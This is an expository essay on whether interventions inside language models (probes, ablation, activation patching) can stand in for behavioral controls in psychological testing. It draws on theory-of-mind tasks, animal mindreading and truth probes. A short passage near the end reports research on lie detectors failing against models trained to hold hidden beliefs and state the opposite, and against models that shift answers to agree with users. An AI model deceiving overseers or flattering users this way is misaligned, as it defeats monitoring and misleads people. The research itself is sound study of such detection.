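# Mechanistic evidence as a substitute for behavioral controls in testing language models

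## What a psychological test can show about a language model

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Psychologists and computer scientists now give these models tests used on people, including tests of reasoning, working memory and theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and see. Models often score well, but researchers disagree about what the scores show, because a model can reach a right answer without using the ability the test measures in people. Psychologists usually address this problem with a behavioral control, a changed or added test item on which the ability and a rival explanation predict different answers. Some researchers propose using mechanistic evidence instead, which they get by intervening on the computation inside the model to find which part causes its answers. The appeal of this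 proposal depends on how well behavioral controls can rule out rival explanations.

### From a score to a capacity

Much of the dispute concerns the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised for children in 1983. A character puts an object somewhere and leaves, someone else moves it, and the experimenter asks where the character will look for it. The right answer is where the character left it. Michal Kosinski tested language models with short written versions of the task. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reprints one of them. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John comes back and doesn't know what happened. The model must complete the sentence "John thinks that the cat is in the". OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 98%.

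Kosinski took such answers as evidence that the model had inferred what John believes. That conclusion depends on an assumption about how right answers are produced. Psychologists have reasons to think that a child who says "basket" has kept track of John's belief, and they know something about the other ways a child might arrive at that answer. Those reasons are about children, so anyone testing a language model has to justify the assumption separately. Below, "the capacity" means what testers want to measure, here the tracking of another's belief, and "an alternative route" means any way of producing the right answers without it.

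Psychologists discuss the link between a score and a capacity as construct validity, and they disagree about what it requires. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the main accounts. Denny Borsboom holds that a test measures a capacity only if the capacity exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane focus on whether evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl define a capacity by its expected relations to tasks and other capacities, so validating a test means checking whether scores correlate as those relations predict. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models because he finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess theory of mind as an internal attribute. If a model reaches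 its score by a route that doesn't involve the capacity, this counts against validity by definition on Borsboom's account, because the capacity did not cause the score. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, it counts against validity only if it disrupts an expected correlation, and the tester has to find which one.

Scores can mislead in the other direction too. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish performance from competence. Performance is how closely a system's behavior meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can do well without being competent, and a student who knows the material can panic and do badly. For machines, Millière and Rathkopf use the example of addition. A program that looks up sums in an enormous memorized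 table is not competent at addition, because it cannot produce a sum that isn't in the table. A program with a general algorithm is competent, even if no human adds that way.

### Routes that bypass the capacity

Memory is the simplest alternative route to a correct answer. Researchers have published false-belief stories for four decades, and a model may have seen a test item, with its answer, during training. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Kosinski guarded against this in later work by having a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. New stories rule out word-for-word recall, but a model could still recall the plot, which stays the same when the cat becomes a violin and John becomes Anna.

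A model may also respond to a surface cue, a feature of the wording that happens to correlate with the right answer. The cat story has several. The basket is the container mentioned in the same sentence as John's action, and it is the one without the cat in it. A model could answer correctly by following a rule such as "name the place where the object is not", which ignores John. Ullman suspected that a model could learn a statistical pattern of this kind from repeated exposure to stories with the same structure.

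Extrapolation from text is harder to exclude, because it requires neither a familiar item nor a crude cue. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, illustrate it with an experiment in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a clinical anxiety questionnaire. GPT-4 scored in the range of no or low anxiety when it received the questionnaire alone, and in the high-anxiety range when it first received a narrative of a car accident or an ambush. A relaxation text partly reversed the increase. Clinical textbooks and first-person reports describe how people answer such questions after trauma and after relaxation, and a model that extrapolates from those descriptions will produce the same rise and fall. Schulz and Scheuber showed the materials to three models from other developers and asked them to predict a human reader's scores. The predictions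 matched the direction and size of both effects. Animal research does not face this rival explanation, because a rat that stops trying to escape electric shocks cannot be extrapolating from written accounts of helplessness.

In most fiction, somebody doesn't know something, so a model has many examples from which to extrapolate to John and his cat. But extrapolation is a weaker objection than memorization, because it explains where the regularity came from without explaining how the model computes its answer. A model might predict text about people well by keeping a record of what each of them has seen, and it would then be both extrapolating from text and tracking beliefs. Schulz and Scheuber concede a similar point about anxiety, that a successful prediction does not show that the process is absent, since a model that had the process would give the same answers.

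### How a control works, and what it leaves open

To build a control, an experimenter states a rival rule and looks for an item on which the rule and the capacity give different answers. In another of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but cannot see inside. Given "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to "chocolate", the correct answer. The rule "repeat what is on the label" also produces that answer. Ullman made the bag transparent, so someone who tracks Sam's belief should now answer "popcorn", while the label rule still gives "chocolate". GPT-3.5 assigned "chocolate" a 95% probability. Ullman made similar changes to both stories, and the last column below gives the probability of the wrong answer.

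| Story | Change | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn bag | The bag is transparent | chocolate, 95% |
| Popcorn bag | Sam cannot read | chocolate, 98% |
| Popcorn bag | A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | chocolate, 97% |
| Popcorn bag | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate, 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | chest (in place of the basket), 94% |
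| Cat | The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | basket, 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | basket, 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket, 99% |

Ullman argued that a few failures can outweigh many successes. His example was a machine that gets a hundred products like 3 × 7 right and fails completely on 213 × 261. Nobody would average the results and report 99% success at multiplication, because the failure is evidence about what the machine had learned.

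The comparison is fair only if the altered item requires nothing beyond the capacity being tested, which is often doubtful. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story in small steps to locate the failure. Their results suggest that models often failed because they missed the ordinary inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it. A model that misses this inference could still track beliefs but attribute the wrong one to Sam. Ullman acknowledged that his changes might expose a failure of scene understanding or relational reasoning. Small details of the text also affected the answers. In the transparent-bag story, GPT-3.5 correctly completed "She loves eating" with popcorn (58%), but an accidental double space earlier in the story changed the answer to chocolate.

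Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar dispute over analogies between strings of letters. Models did well on the ordinary alphabet and worse on a scrambled one, which Lewis and Mitchell interpreted as a lack of general analogical ability. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models do badly without a tool. Both sides accept the scores but disagree about which ability the scrambled-alphabet control tested.

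GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and Ullman expected later models to pass his variations, but he thought this would not settle whether they have theory of mind. Kosinski had argued that either models that pass the tests have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it in people either. Ullman answered that a test can be valid for children, who receive orders of magnitude less input than a language model and probably have a different structure, and still be invalid for a machine. People already consider the source when they judge behavior, which is why they don't feel rude for ignoring "have a nice day" when it comes from a recording triggered by a motion detector.

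Each control excludes only the rival explanations somebody has thought of, so controls do not settle the matter. A model that passes the transparent-bag story may track what Sam sees, or it may use the label rule with an exception for words like "glass" and "transparent". Another item can test for that exception, but a model that passes it may have a longer list of exceptions. If the training text were small, researchers could at least check which regularities it contained, but training texts run to trillions of words, and developers of the most capable models usually do not publish them. Even when researchers have the text, searching it for a test item finds copies and near-copies, but not the thousands of differently worded passages that together teach the same pattern.

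Publication makes this worse because later models can train on a published control, so passing it means less each year. Ullman declined to supply a systematic generator of variations because he expected models to train on its output and do better on future items without anyone learning what they had acquired. He added in a footnote that his own paper was probably harming later researchers in this way, and apologized.

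### The logical problem in animal research

Students of animal behavior had reached a similar impasse two decades earlier over whether chimpanzees predict what others will do from what those others see or know. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argued that the usual experiments could not settle the question. In one experiment, by Hare, Call and Tomasello, a subordinate chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for food in one of two cups. The subordinate went for the food more often when the dominant had not watched the experimenter hide it. It could have been reasoning about what the dominant knew, but it could equally have been following a rule to leave food alone if its competitor was present and facing the food when it was hidden. The experimenters then replaced the dominant who had watched with one who had not. The rule covered this case too, since the newcomer had not been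 present. Povinelli and Vonk expected further controls to meet the same problem, with "no end in sight."

The philosopher Robert Lurz turned the objection into a procedure, which Buckner describes in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*. It starts with any hypothesis that an animal predicts another's behavior by attributing a mental state to it. The animal cannot observe the mental state, so it must base the attribution on something observable, such as an open line between the other's eyes and the food. Removing the mental state, so that the animal predicts the behavior directly from what it observes, produces a behavior-reading hypothesis that fits the same data. Philosophers call this the logical problem.

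Some researchers responded by proposing cleverer experiments. Povinelli and Vonk, adapting a suggestion by Cecilia Heyes, proposed letting a chimpanzee put two buckets over her head, one that blocks her sight and one she can see through. She would then meet people wearing the buckets. She has never seen how people behave while wearing them, so if she begs only from the person who can see, she must be drawing on her own experience of seeing. Kristin Andrews objected that this design is open to Povinelli and Vonk's own criticism, and called for experiments on whether animals look for explanations of odd behavior.

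In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues ran a test on the same principle with 47 apes. Each ape first learned at close range that a cloth barrier was opaque, or that an identical-looking one was translucent. All the apes then watched the same film, in which a man hid behind the barrier while another character moved an object and took it away. Apes who knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the object, as if expecting him to search there. The other apes showed no such preference. The difference in looking time was statistically significant (p = 0.033, among the 30 apes who looked at either box), but there was no such difference in which box the apes looked at first. Kano and colleagues acknowledged that the apes might still have been following a revised rule, having learned whether the barrier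 blocks a line of sight and applied what they already knew about agents whose line of sight is blocked. In Buckner's analysis, Lurz's own design, with real and fake bananas behind colored screens, has the same problem, because an ape could learn that a yellow object behind a red screen has the same consequences for behavior as an orange object in plain view.

Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, gave a different answer. Mindreaders are not telepathic. They infer a mental state from a situation and behavior from the mental state, so they also know that the situation leads to the behavior. A behavior-reading hypothesis must therefore exist for any single experiment, however good the design, and demanding that experiments exclude it amounts to a general skepticism about unobservable things that would undo most of science. Halina's evidence comes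 from experiments taken together. Chimpanzees treat another individual as not seeing when its eyes are closed, when its head is turned and when a barrier stands in the way. These situations have no observable cue in common, only the fact that the other individual does not see. Defenders of behavior rules can explain these results only by adding a new rule after every finding, so their account predicts nothing in advance.

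Her reply is somewhat weaker when the subject is a language model. Critics of the chimpanzee experiments have to invent the extra rules and have little independent reason to believe in them. But even before any experiment, there is reason to suspect that a language model has learned such rules, because training adjusts it to whatever regularities help it predict text, and that text describes closed eyes, turned heads and barriers many times. The situations may also share an observable cue. Kosinski's cat story, for example, includes the statement that John "doesn't know what happened", and a phrase like that can accompany almost any false belief in print. Varied tests still provide some evidence, because a model that passes a wide range of unrelated variations needs a rule that applies widely, and at some point it becomes hard to say how such a rule differs from the capacity being tested.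 Buckner thinks the animal debate stalled at this point because the parties had never agreed on what it takes to represent a mental state as opposed to the evidence for it.

### The parts of a transformer

Unlike the chimpanzee researchers, researchers who study a language model can read and change every number it computes on the way to an answer, if its developer has published the parameters. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Researchers describe experiments on a transformer's internal computations in terms of a few of its parts.

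A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream works like a running total. The model consists of layers, often several dozen, and each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this in two steps:

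x → x + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

x → x + (output of the multilayer perceptron)

Here x is the vector at one position. Every component adds to the same total, so a later layer can use what any earlier layer added.

Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. A head computes a query vector for the position it is updating, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then averages the values using these weights and multiplies the result by a matrix so that it can be added to the residual stream. In the cat story, a head working at the final "the" could put most of its weight on "basket" and so bring information about the basket to the position where the model must produce its answer.

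The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The resulting number determines how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with published parameters, has a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide and 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons.

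Activations are the numbers the model computes at any of these places while it processes an input. They differ from the parameters, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, such as 98% for "basket". One run from the input to these probabilities is a forward pass. To write a longer text, the model adds a chosen token to the input and makes another pass.

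The number of layers limits how many sequential steps of computation a model can do in a single pass. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that transformers cannot solve many sequential problems in one pass, and note that models do much better when they first write out a chain of thought, which later passes can read. A model that answers the cat story directly has no chain of thought to read. Anything it has worked out about John's absence must be in the activations at the tokens of the story and the question, and it can affect the answer only if attention heads carry it to the last position or the layers compute it there.

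## The case for looking inside the model

If everything a model computes about John must be in its activations, researchers can change those activations and see whether the answer changes. The proposal to use mechanistic evidence in place of behavioral controls starts from this possibility. The argument runs as follows.

1. Right answers on a test show that a model has the capacity only if researchers can rule out alternative routes to those answers.
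2. Behavioral controls rule out alternative routes one at a time, and only the ones somebody has thought of.
3. Some computation inside the model produces its answers, and interventions can show which one.
4. Researchers who know which computation produces the answers do not need to rule out the others one by one.
5. Researchers can recognize whether that computation amounts to the capacity.
6. So interventions can show that the capacity produces the answers, without a control for each rival.

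If researchers know which computation produces a model's behavior, it is hard to fault them for dismissing rival explanations without testing each one. The argument depends much more on whether interventions show which computation is at work, and on whether researchers would recognize the capacity they were testing for if they found it.

### What the proponents claim

In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner treat memorization as the null hypothesis. They cite work showing that neural networks have the capacity for it. The networks learned randomly assigned labels for huge numbers of data points, where there was no pattern to learn. Millière and Buckner don't think memorization explains everything language models do, but they acknowledge that this leaves open what the models do instead. Saying that a model only predicts the next token or only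 multiplies matrices doesn't settle the question. They call this a "re-description fallacy" because it leaves out how the model's parts produce a particular answer.

Millière and Buckner want causal evidence, in a sense they take from the philosopher James Woodward. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else in the system stays fixed. Biologists apply this idea when they remove a gene or switch off a group of neurons. Researchers who study an artificial network can intervene on any activation, with more control than neuroscientists have over brains. Millière and Buckner conclude that interventions are a more promising way to understand models than behavioral tests. This claim is weaker than saying that behavioral controls are unnecessary.

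A probe is a small classifier trained to read information out of a model's activations, and its success doesn't show that the model uses that information. If someone throws block letters into a pond, good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates the problem with Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any description of the board. Probes could still read from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a powerful enough probe might have recovered the list of moves from the activations, learned the rules during its own training, and computed the state of the board from them.

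Li and colleagues addressed this worry by editing the activations to encode a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. Goldstein and Levinstein regard such results as strong evidence that the model itself uses the representation. They don't conclude that language models have beliefs and desires, because they think this also requires stable dispositions to act. They look for those dispositions in how models behave in games, and find the evidence inconclusive. So even their argument relies on behavior for part of the claim.

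Millière and Buckner's clearest example against memorization comes from small transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The models first memorized the sums in their training set, then gradually built a general method that turns each number into a rotation and combines the rotations. While this method was forming, the models still did badly on sums they had not seen, and their scores on those sums jumped only once training had removed the memorized answers. Someone who saw only the scores halfway through would have concluded that the models had only memorized. But these were tiny models trained on a single task, so the example provides little evidence about how a large language model answers a question about John.

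### Three levels of evidence

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, rank the kinds of evidence in three levels. They illustrate these with a false-belief story in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away.

At the behavioral level, testers score the model's answers. They can do this with any model and compare the scores with people's, but the scores don't rule out other ways of reaching the same answers. At the representational level, researchers use a probe to find out whether the activations encode where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. The model may encode this belief without using it. At the mechanistic level, researchers change the encoded belief from the blue cupboard to the green one. If the model now answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, the encoded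 belief probably helps cause its answer.

Van Duijn and colleagues consider mechanistic evidence the strongest kind for claims about cognition, but they find little of it, partly because gathering it requires access to a model's parameters. They rate the amount of evidence for language models studied on their own as follows.

| Topic | Behavioral | Representational | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|
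| Understanding language | extensive | growing | sparse |
| Models of the world | growing | growing | growing |
| Theory of mind | extensive | sparse | sparse |
| Self-knowledge | growing | sparse | sparse |
| Consciousness | sparse | hardly any | sparse |

The evidence on models of the world comes mostly from narrow domains such as Othello. Van Duijn and colleagues list no mechanistic evidence on any of these topics for language models that act as agents, using tools or interacting with others. They also don't suggest that the strongest level of evidence can replace the other two. In their view, a claim about a capacity has a high degree of support when the model's behavior holds up under changes to the test, the model encodes the relevant information, and that information causes its answers.

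Others give internal evidence a smaller role. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, agree that a model can match human behavior by a different mechanism, but they call the study of its internals a "secondary route". They want researchers to establish a close match with human behavior first, and only then to test by intervention whether the model works as the psychological theory predicts. One reason is that layers and attention heads don't correspond neatly to capacities like working memory or analogical mapping. This makes such capacities harder to recognize inside a model, even for someone who can follow the computation.

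*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) compares the new interest in model internals to psychology's turn away from behaviorism in the 1960s, when psychologists began to explain what people do by mental representations and processes rather than by stimulus and response alone. But they inferred those processes largely from behavior, such as patterns of error and reaction times, so the comparison doesn't support giving up behavioral tests. Davies and Khakzar describe the two approaches as complementary.

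### How an intervention decided between theories of helplessness

The best precedent for the proposal comes from research on animals. In the 1960s, two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania found by accident that after 64 unavoidable shocks, each paired with a tone, dogs failed to escape later shocks even though they only had to jump over a small hurdle. Two other students in the same laboratory, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, set out to explain this.

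*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the experiment that followed. Some dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel. Seligman and Maier paired each of them with a second dog, whose shocks began and ended at the same moments whatever it did. A third group received no shocks. Only the dogs that could not end their shocks later failed to learn to escape. They had received the same shocks as their partners, so the shocks alone could not explain the difference.

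Seligman and Maier concluded that the helpless dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. In terms of probabilities, they had learned that for everything they could do,

P(shock ends | the dog acts) = P(shock ends | the dog does not act)

The animals expected this to hold in the new box too, and stopped trying. But a different account fits the same results. Passivity may be the default response to prolonged shock, and an animal that can end the shocks may learn that it has control, which suppresses the passivity. The two accounts differ on whether the helpless animal or the escaping one has learned something. As Schulz and Scheuber point out, both predict the same behavior in every shock experiment, so decades of such experiments could not decide between them.

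For a long time, nobody in the laboratory was trying to decide between the two explanations. Baratta and colleagues write that they had not considered that control might be what the animal learns. But the dogs' failure to escape wore off after two or three days, which is surprisingly soon if they had learned it.

Work on the brain then gave them reason to reconsider. Inescapable shocks strongly activated the serotonin cells in a rat's dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem, but escapable shocks did not. The nucleus has only about 30,000 neurons and none of the sensory and motor inputs needed to detect whether the rat's actions were ending the shocks, so another region probably detected this and sent the nucleus a signal. Almost all of the nucleus's direct input from the cortex comes from the medial prefrontal cortex, and there was evidence that this input inhibits the nucleus.

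Amat and colleagues silenced the ventral part of the medial prefrontal cortex in rats while the animals turned a wheel to end shocks. The review *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* reports that they used the drug muscimol and also measured serotonin in the dorsal raphe nucleus. If helplessness is a learned expectation, a rat that can end its shocks learns nothing harmful and needs no protection, so silencing the region should make no difference. If passivity is the default, the silenced rats should lose the protection that control gives. The silenced rats still learned to turn the wheel, but in a different escape task the next day, they were as passive as rats that had no control over their shocks. From this result and later studies of the circuit, Maier and Seligman concluded that their original theory was backward.

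This case supports the proposal because an intervention separated accounts that shock experiments had not, and because studying the brain helped the researchers find an account they had overlooked. But Amat and colleagues tested only two accounts, which disagreed about one region of the brain. Any third account that also gave that region a protective role would have passed the same test, so the result did not rule out every rival or establish what produces passivity in general. The researchers also relied on behavior, because their evidence that rats had lost protection was how those rats acted in the escape task compared with rats that had never had control.

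### Why an intervention is a partial substitute

An example with invented numbers illustrates how far an intervention can replace controls. Suppose a model might answer false-belief stories by one of two routes. Route A tracks beliefs, and route B follows a surface cue such as "name the place where the object is not". Before seeing any results, a researcher assigns a probability of 0.3 to A and 0.7 to B. The probability of passing an ordinary test is 0.9 under A and 0.8 under B. If the model passes, the probability of A rises only to about 0.33.

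Next, the researcher tries patching, which means replacing an activation with the one the model computed on another input. The model reads the cat story, but the activations that encode John's absence come from a version in which he stays and watches Mark move the cat. The model's answer changes from "basket" to "box". A model that tracks beliefs should do this, so the result has probability 0.9 under A. A model that follows the surface cue should go on answering "basket", because the cat is in the box either way, so the result has probability 0.05 under B. If the two results are independent of each other given the route, the probability of A is now

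0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.243 / 0.271 ≈ 0.90

The calculation behind this apparent success for the proposal assumes that A and B are the only possible routes. Suppose there is also a route C, a general lookup that compares the story with a vast store of remembered ones and gives the answer that followed in the closest matches. If C matches partly on whether the character was present, patching will lead it to stories in which the character saw the move, and it will also answer "box". Suppose C predicts both results as well as A does, and is given 0.2 of the probability that B had.

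| Route | Before | Passes the test | Patching result | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tracks beliefs | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| B: surface cue | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C: general lookup | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.38 |

The experiment, its result and the initial probability of A are the same as before, but A ends at about 0.57 instead of 0.90. Patching has nearly eliminated the surface cue as an explanation, but it has not separated belief tracking from the lookup. The ratio between those two is still 3 to 2, and repeating the experiment would not change it. So the claim that interventions show which computation produces the answers assumes that rival explanations have already been excluded. The researcher observes only that the answer depends on certain activations in the way A predicts, and other routes may produce the same dependence.

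The argument in Yetman (2025), *Representation in large language models*, faces this risk. Yetman asks whether language models process representations, as animals are thought to do, or rely entirely on memorization and table lookup. Yetman argues that lookup fails to explain some of what models do, which leaves representations as the only plausible alternative. Because this argument works by elimination, it depends on the list of alternatives being complete.

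A behavioral control with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 would also have raised A to 0.90, and C would have lowered it again in the same way, so the arithmetic doesn't require the second result to come from inside the model. The case for interventions rests on the claim that they can exclude rival explanations that controls have trouble excluding, and there are reasons to believe this. A surface rule with enough exceptions can match belief tracking on every story anyone writes, but it may respond differently when researchers change what the model has encoded about John. Publication also damages interventions less than controls, because a model that has already read the story and its answer still has to compute the answer somehow, and researchers can study that computation.

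Interventions also help rule out extrapolation from text as an explanation. Schulz and Scheuber note that when researchers change a model's activations but keep the input the same, extrapolation from that input can't explain a change in the answer, because the training text predicts the same answer in both conditions. A behavioral control changes the wording, which can itself call for a different continuation. Interventions don't exclude a lookup like C, however, because it extrapolates from remembered stories using the same activations that the researchers changed.

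A behavioral control might give stronger evidence against C. If a story's plot is unlike that of any story the model remembers, a lookup should fail but belief tracking should still work. Suppose the probability of a right answer to such a story is 0.9 under A and 0.1 under C. A right answer would then raise the odds of A over C from 3:2 to 27:2. A second intervention could have the same effect if its expected result differed between A and C. In either case, the researcher has to think of C before designing the experiment.

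## How causal interventions identify a computation

Methods for studying a model's internals differ in how well they distinguish between explanations such as belief tracking and lookup. A probe shows that information is present in the activations. Ablation shows that a component matters to the answer, and patching shows what information the component carries. Causal abstraction tests a proposed algorithm one step at a time.

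### Probes for truth

A probe can mislead because a model may contain information that it never uses. It can also mislead at an earlier stage, because it may be detecting something other than what its makers trained it to detect. The best-documented case is a probe for truth.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They trained it on five sets of statements, on subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning about one subject. Its accuracy was high.

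Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifier for a larger model, Meta's LLaMA 30b, and tested it on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Its accuracy was 81–83% on scientific facts but only 37–41% on their negations. About half the statements were true, so guessing would give about 50%. A score well below that means the classifier was detecting something that tends to go with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to 53–60%.

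*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) suggests that a probe trained to detect truth could be detecting close association instead. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, so a probe for association correctly labels "The city of Paris is in France" as true, but it also labels "The city of Paris is not in France" as true. The negated statements were in effect a behavioral control on the probe, much like Ullman's transparent bag. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements together with their negations, association no longer predicted the right label, and the probes did better on new kinds of statements.

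Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure mathematically. They found that the activation at the end of a statement is roughly

activation ≈ m + t·G + t·p·P

Here m is the average activation for the subject, t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. G and P are fixed vectors, or directions. G points from false to true in every case, but the effect of P reverses when the statement contains "not". True and false plain statements therefore differ by 2(G + P), and a probe trained only on those will roughly learn the direction G + P. True and false negated statements differ by 2(G − P). Along the direction the probe has learned, that difference is proportional to

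(G + P)·(G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

If P is longer than G, the result is negative, and the probe labels true negated statements as false. Bürger and colleagues trained on both affirmative and negated statements to isolate G. The detector they built from the two directions was 94% accurate, including on lies models told in more realistic scenarios.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) later found limits to this repair in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained probes on plain statements at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how often each probe ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means every pair is ranked backward. On negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, but probes from the middle layers did well. Counting statements were harder. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in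 a given country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82.

Lies are harder to detect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. On the same measure, these probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

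A probe for where John thinks the cat is would have the same problem. If John always believes the cat is in the first container in each training story, the probe may learn to detect which container came first. Researchers would need stories in which the two differ, so they still have to design controls when they look inside the model.

### Removing a component

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe can read, researchers have to intervene on the model. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which they remove the contribution of a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer and measure how much worse the model does.

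When researchers remove a neuron's activation, they have to choose a value to replace it. Suppose the activation is always between 4.8 and 5.2. Setting it to zero removes the small variation across inputs, but also a constant of about 5 that later layers may rely on. The model may then fail because those layers receive a value that never occurred in training. Setting the activation to its average of 5 keeps the constant and removes only the variation.

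A drop in performance after a component is switched off shows that the answer depends on the component, but not what the component does. Unplugging a computer stops it from playing chess, but the power cable doesn't contain the chess program. The absence of a drop is also hard to interpret, because if two attention heads do the same job, removing either one may change nothing. Millière and Buckner note that researchers can switch off many attention heads in trained models with little effect, partly because some heads are redundant.

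Another problem with ablating single neurons is that many respond to several unrelated properties. Removing one damages several kinds of processing, and the property of interest may survive in other neurons. Millière and Buckner describe a more selective method by Ravfogel and colleagues, which removes information instead of a component. Researchers train a probe to detect a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, and delete the part of each activation along the probe's direction. They then train a new probe on what is left and repeat the process until no such probe can detect the property. If the model then gets worse at matching verbs to nouns, it was probably using that information.

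### Patching

Patching can show more than ablation because it replaces one piece of information with another, which lets researchers predict a specific new answer. In an example from Millière and Buckner, a model reads "The capital of Germany is" while researchers replace one of its activations with the corresponding one from "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the model uses it. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Berlin", but few would make it answer "Paris".

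Marks and Tegmark used patching to find where a model encodes the truth of a statement. Their prompt gave two statements labeled true or false, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced activations one at a time with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. For each position and layer, they recorded how far the answer moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of activations had a large effect. The first, at the name of the city, probably encoded which city it was. The second, at the end of the prompt, encoded the answer. The third was at the end of the statement, before "This statement is:", and they hypothesized that it stores whether the statement is true.

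The patch alone couldn't establish this, because it carries over everything that differs between the two prompts at that place. The Chicago and Toronto statements differ in truth, but also in which city they name and how closely that city is associated with Canada. Marks and Tegmark therefore tried a narrower intervention. They took truth directions from statements about cities and added or subtracted them at the same places while the model judged Spanish translations, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", for which information about cities should be of no use.

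They measured the effect on a scale from 0 to 1. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. For false statements that the intervention is supposed to make the model accept, the effect is

(D after the intervention − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones. The table gives results for LLaMA-2-13B.

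| Training data | How the direction was found | False → true | True → false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Statements about cities | Difference between averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference between averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates true statements from false ones, while the difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their directions had very different effects on the model. So a probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the model uses the direction the probe found.

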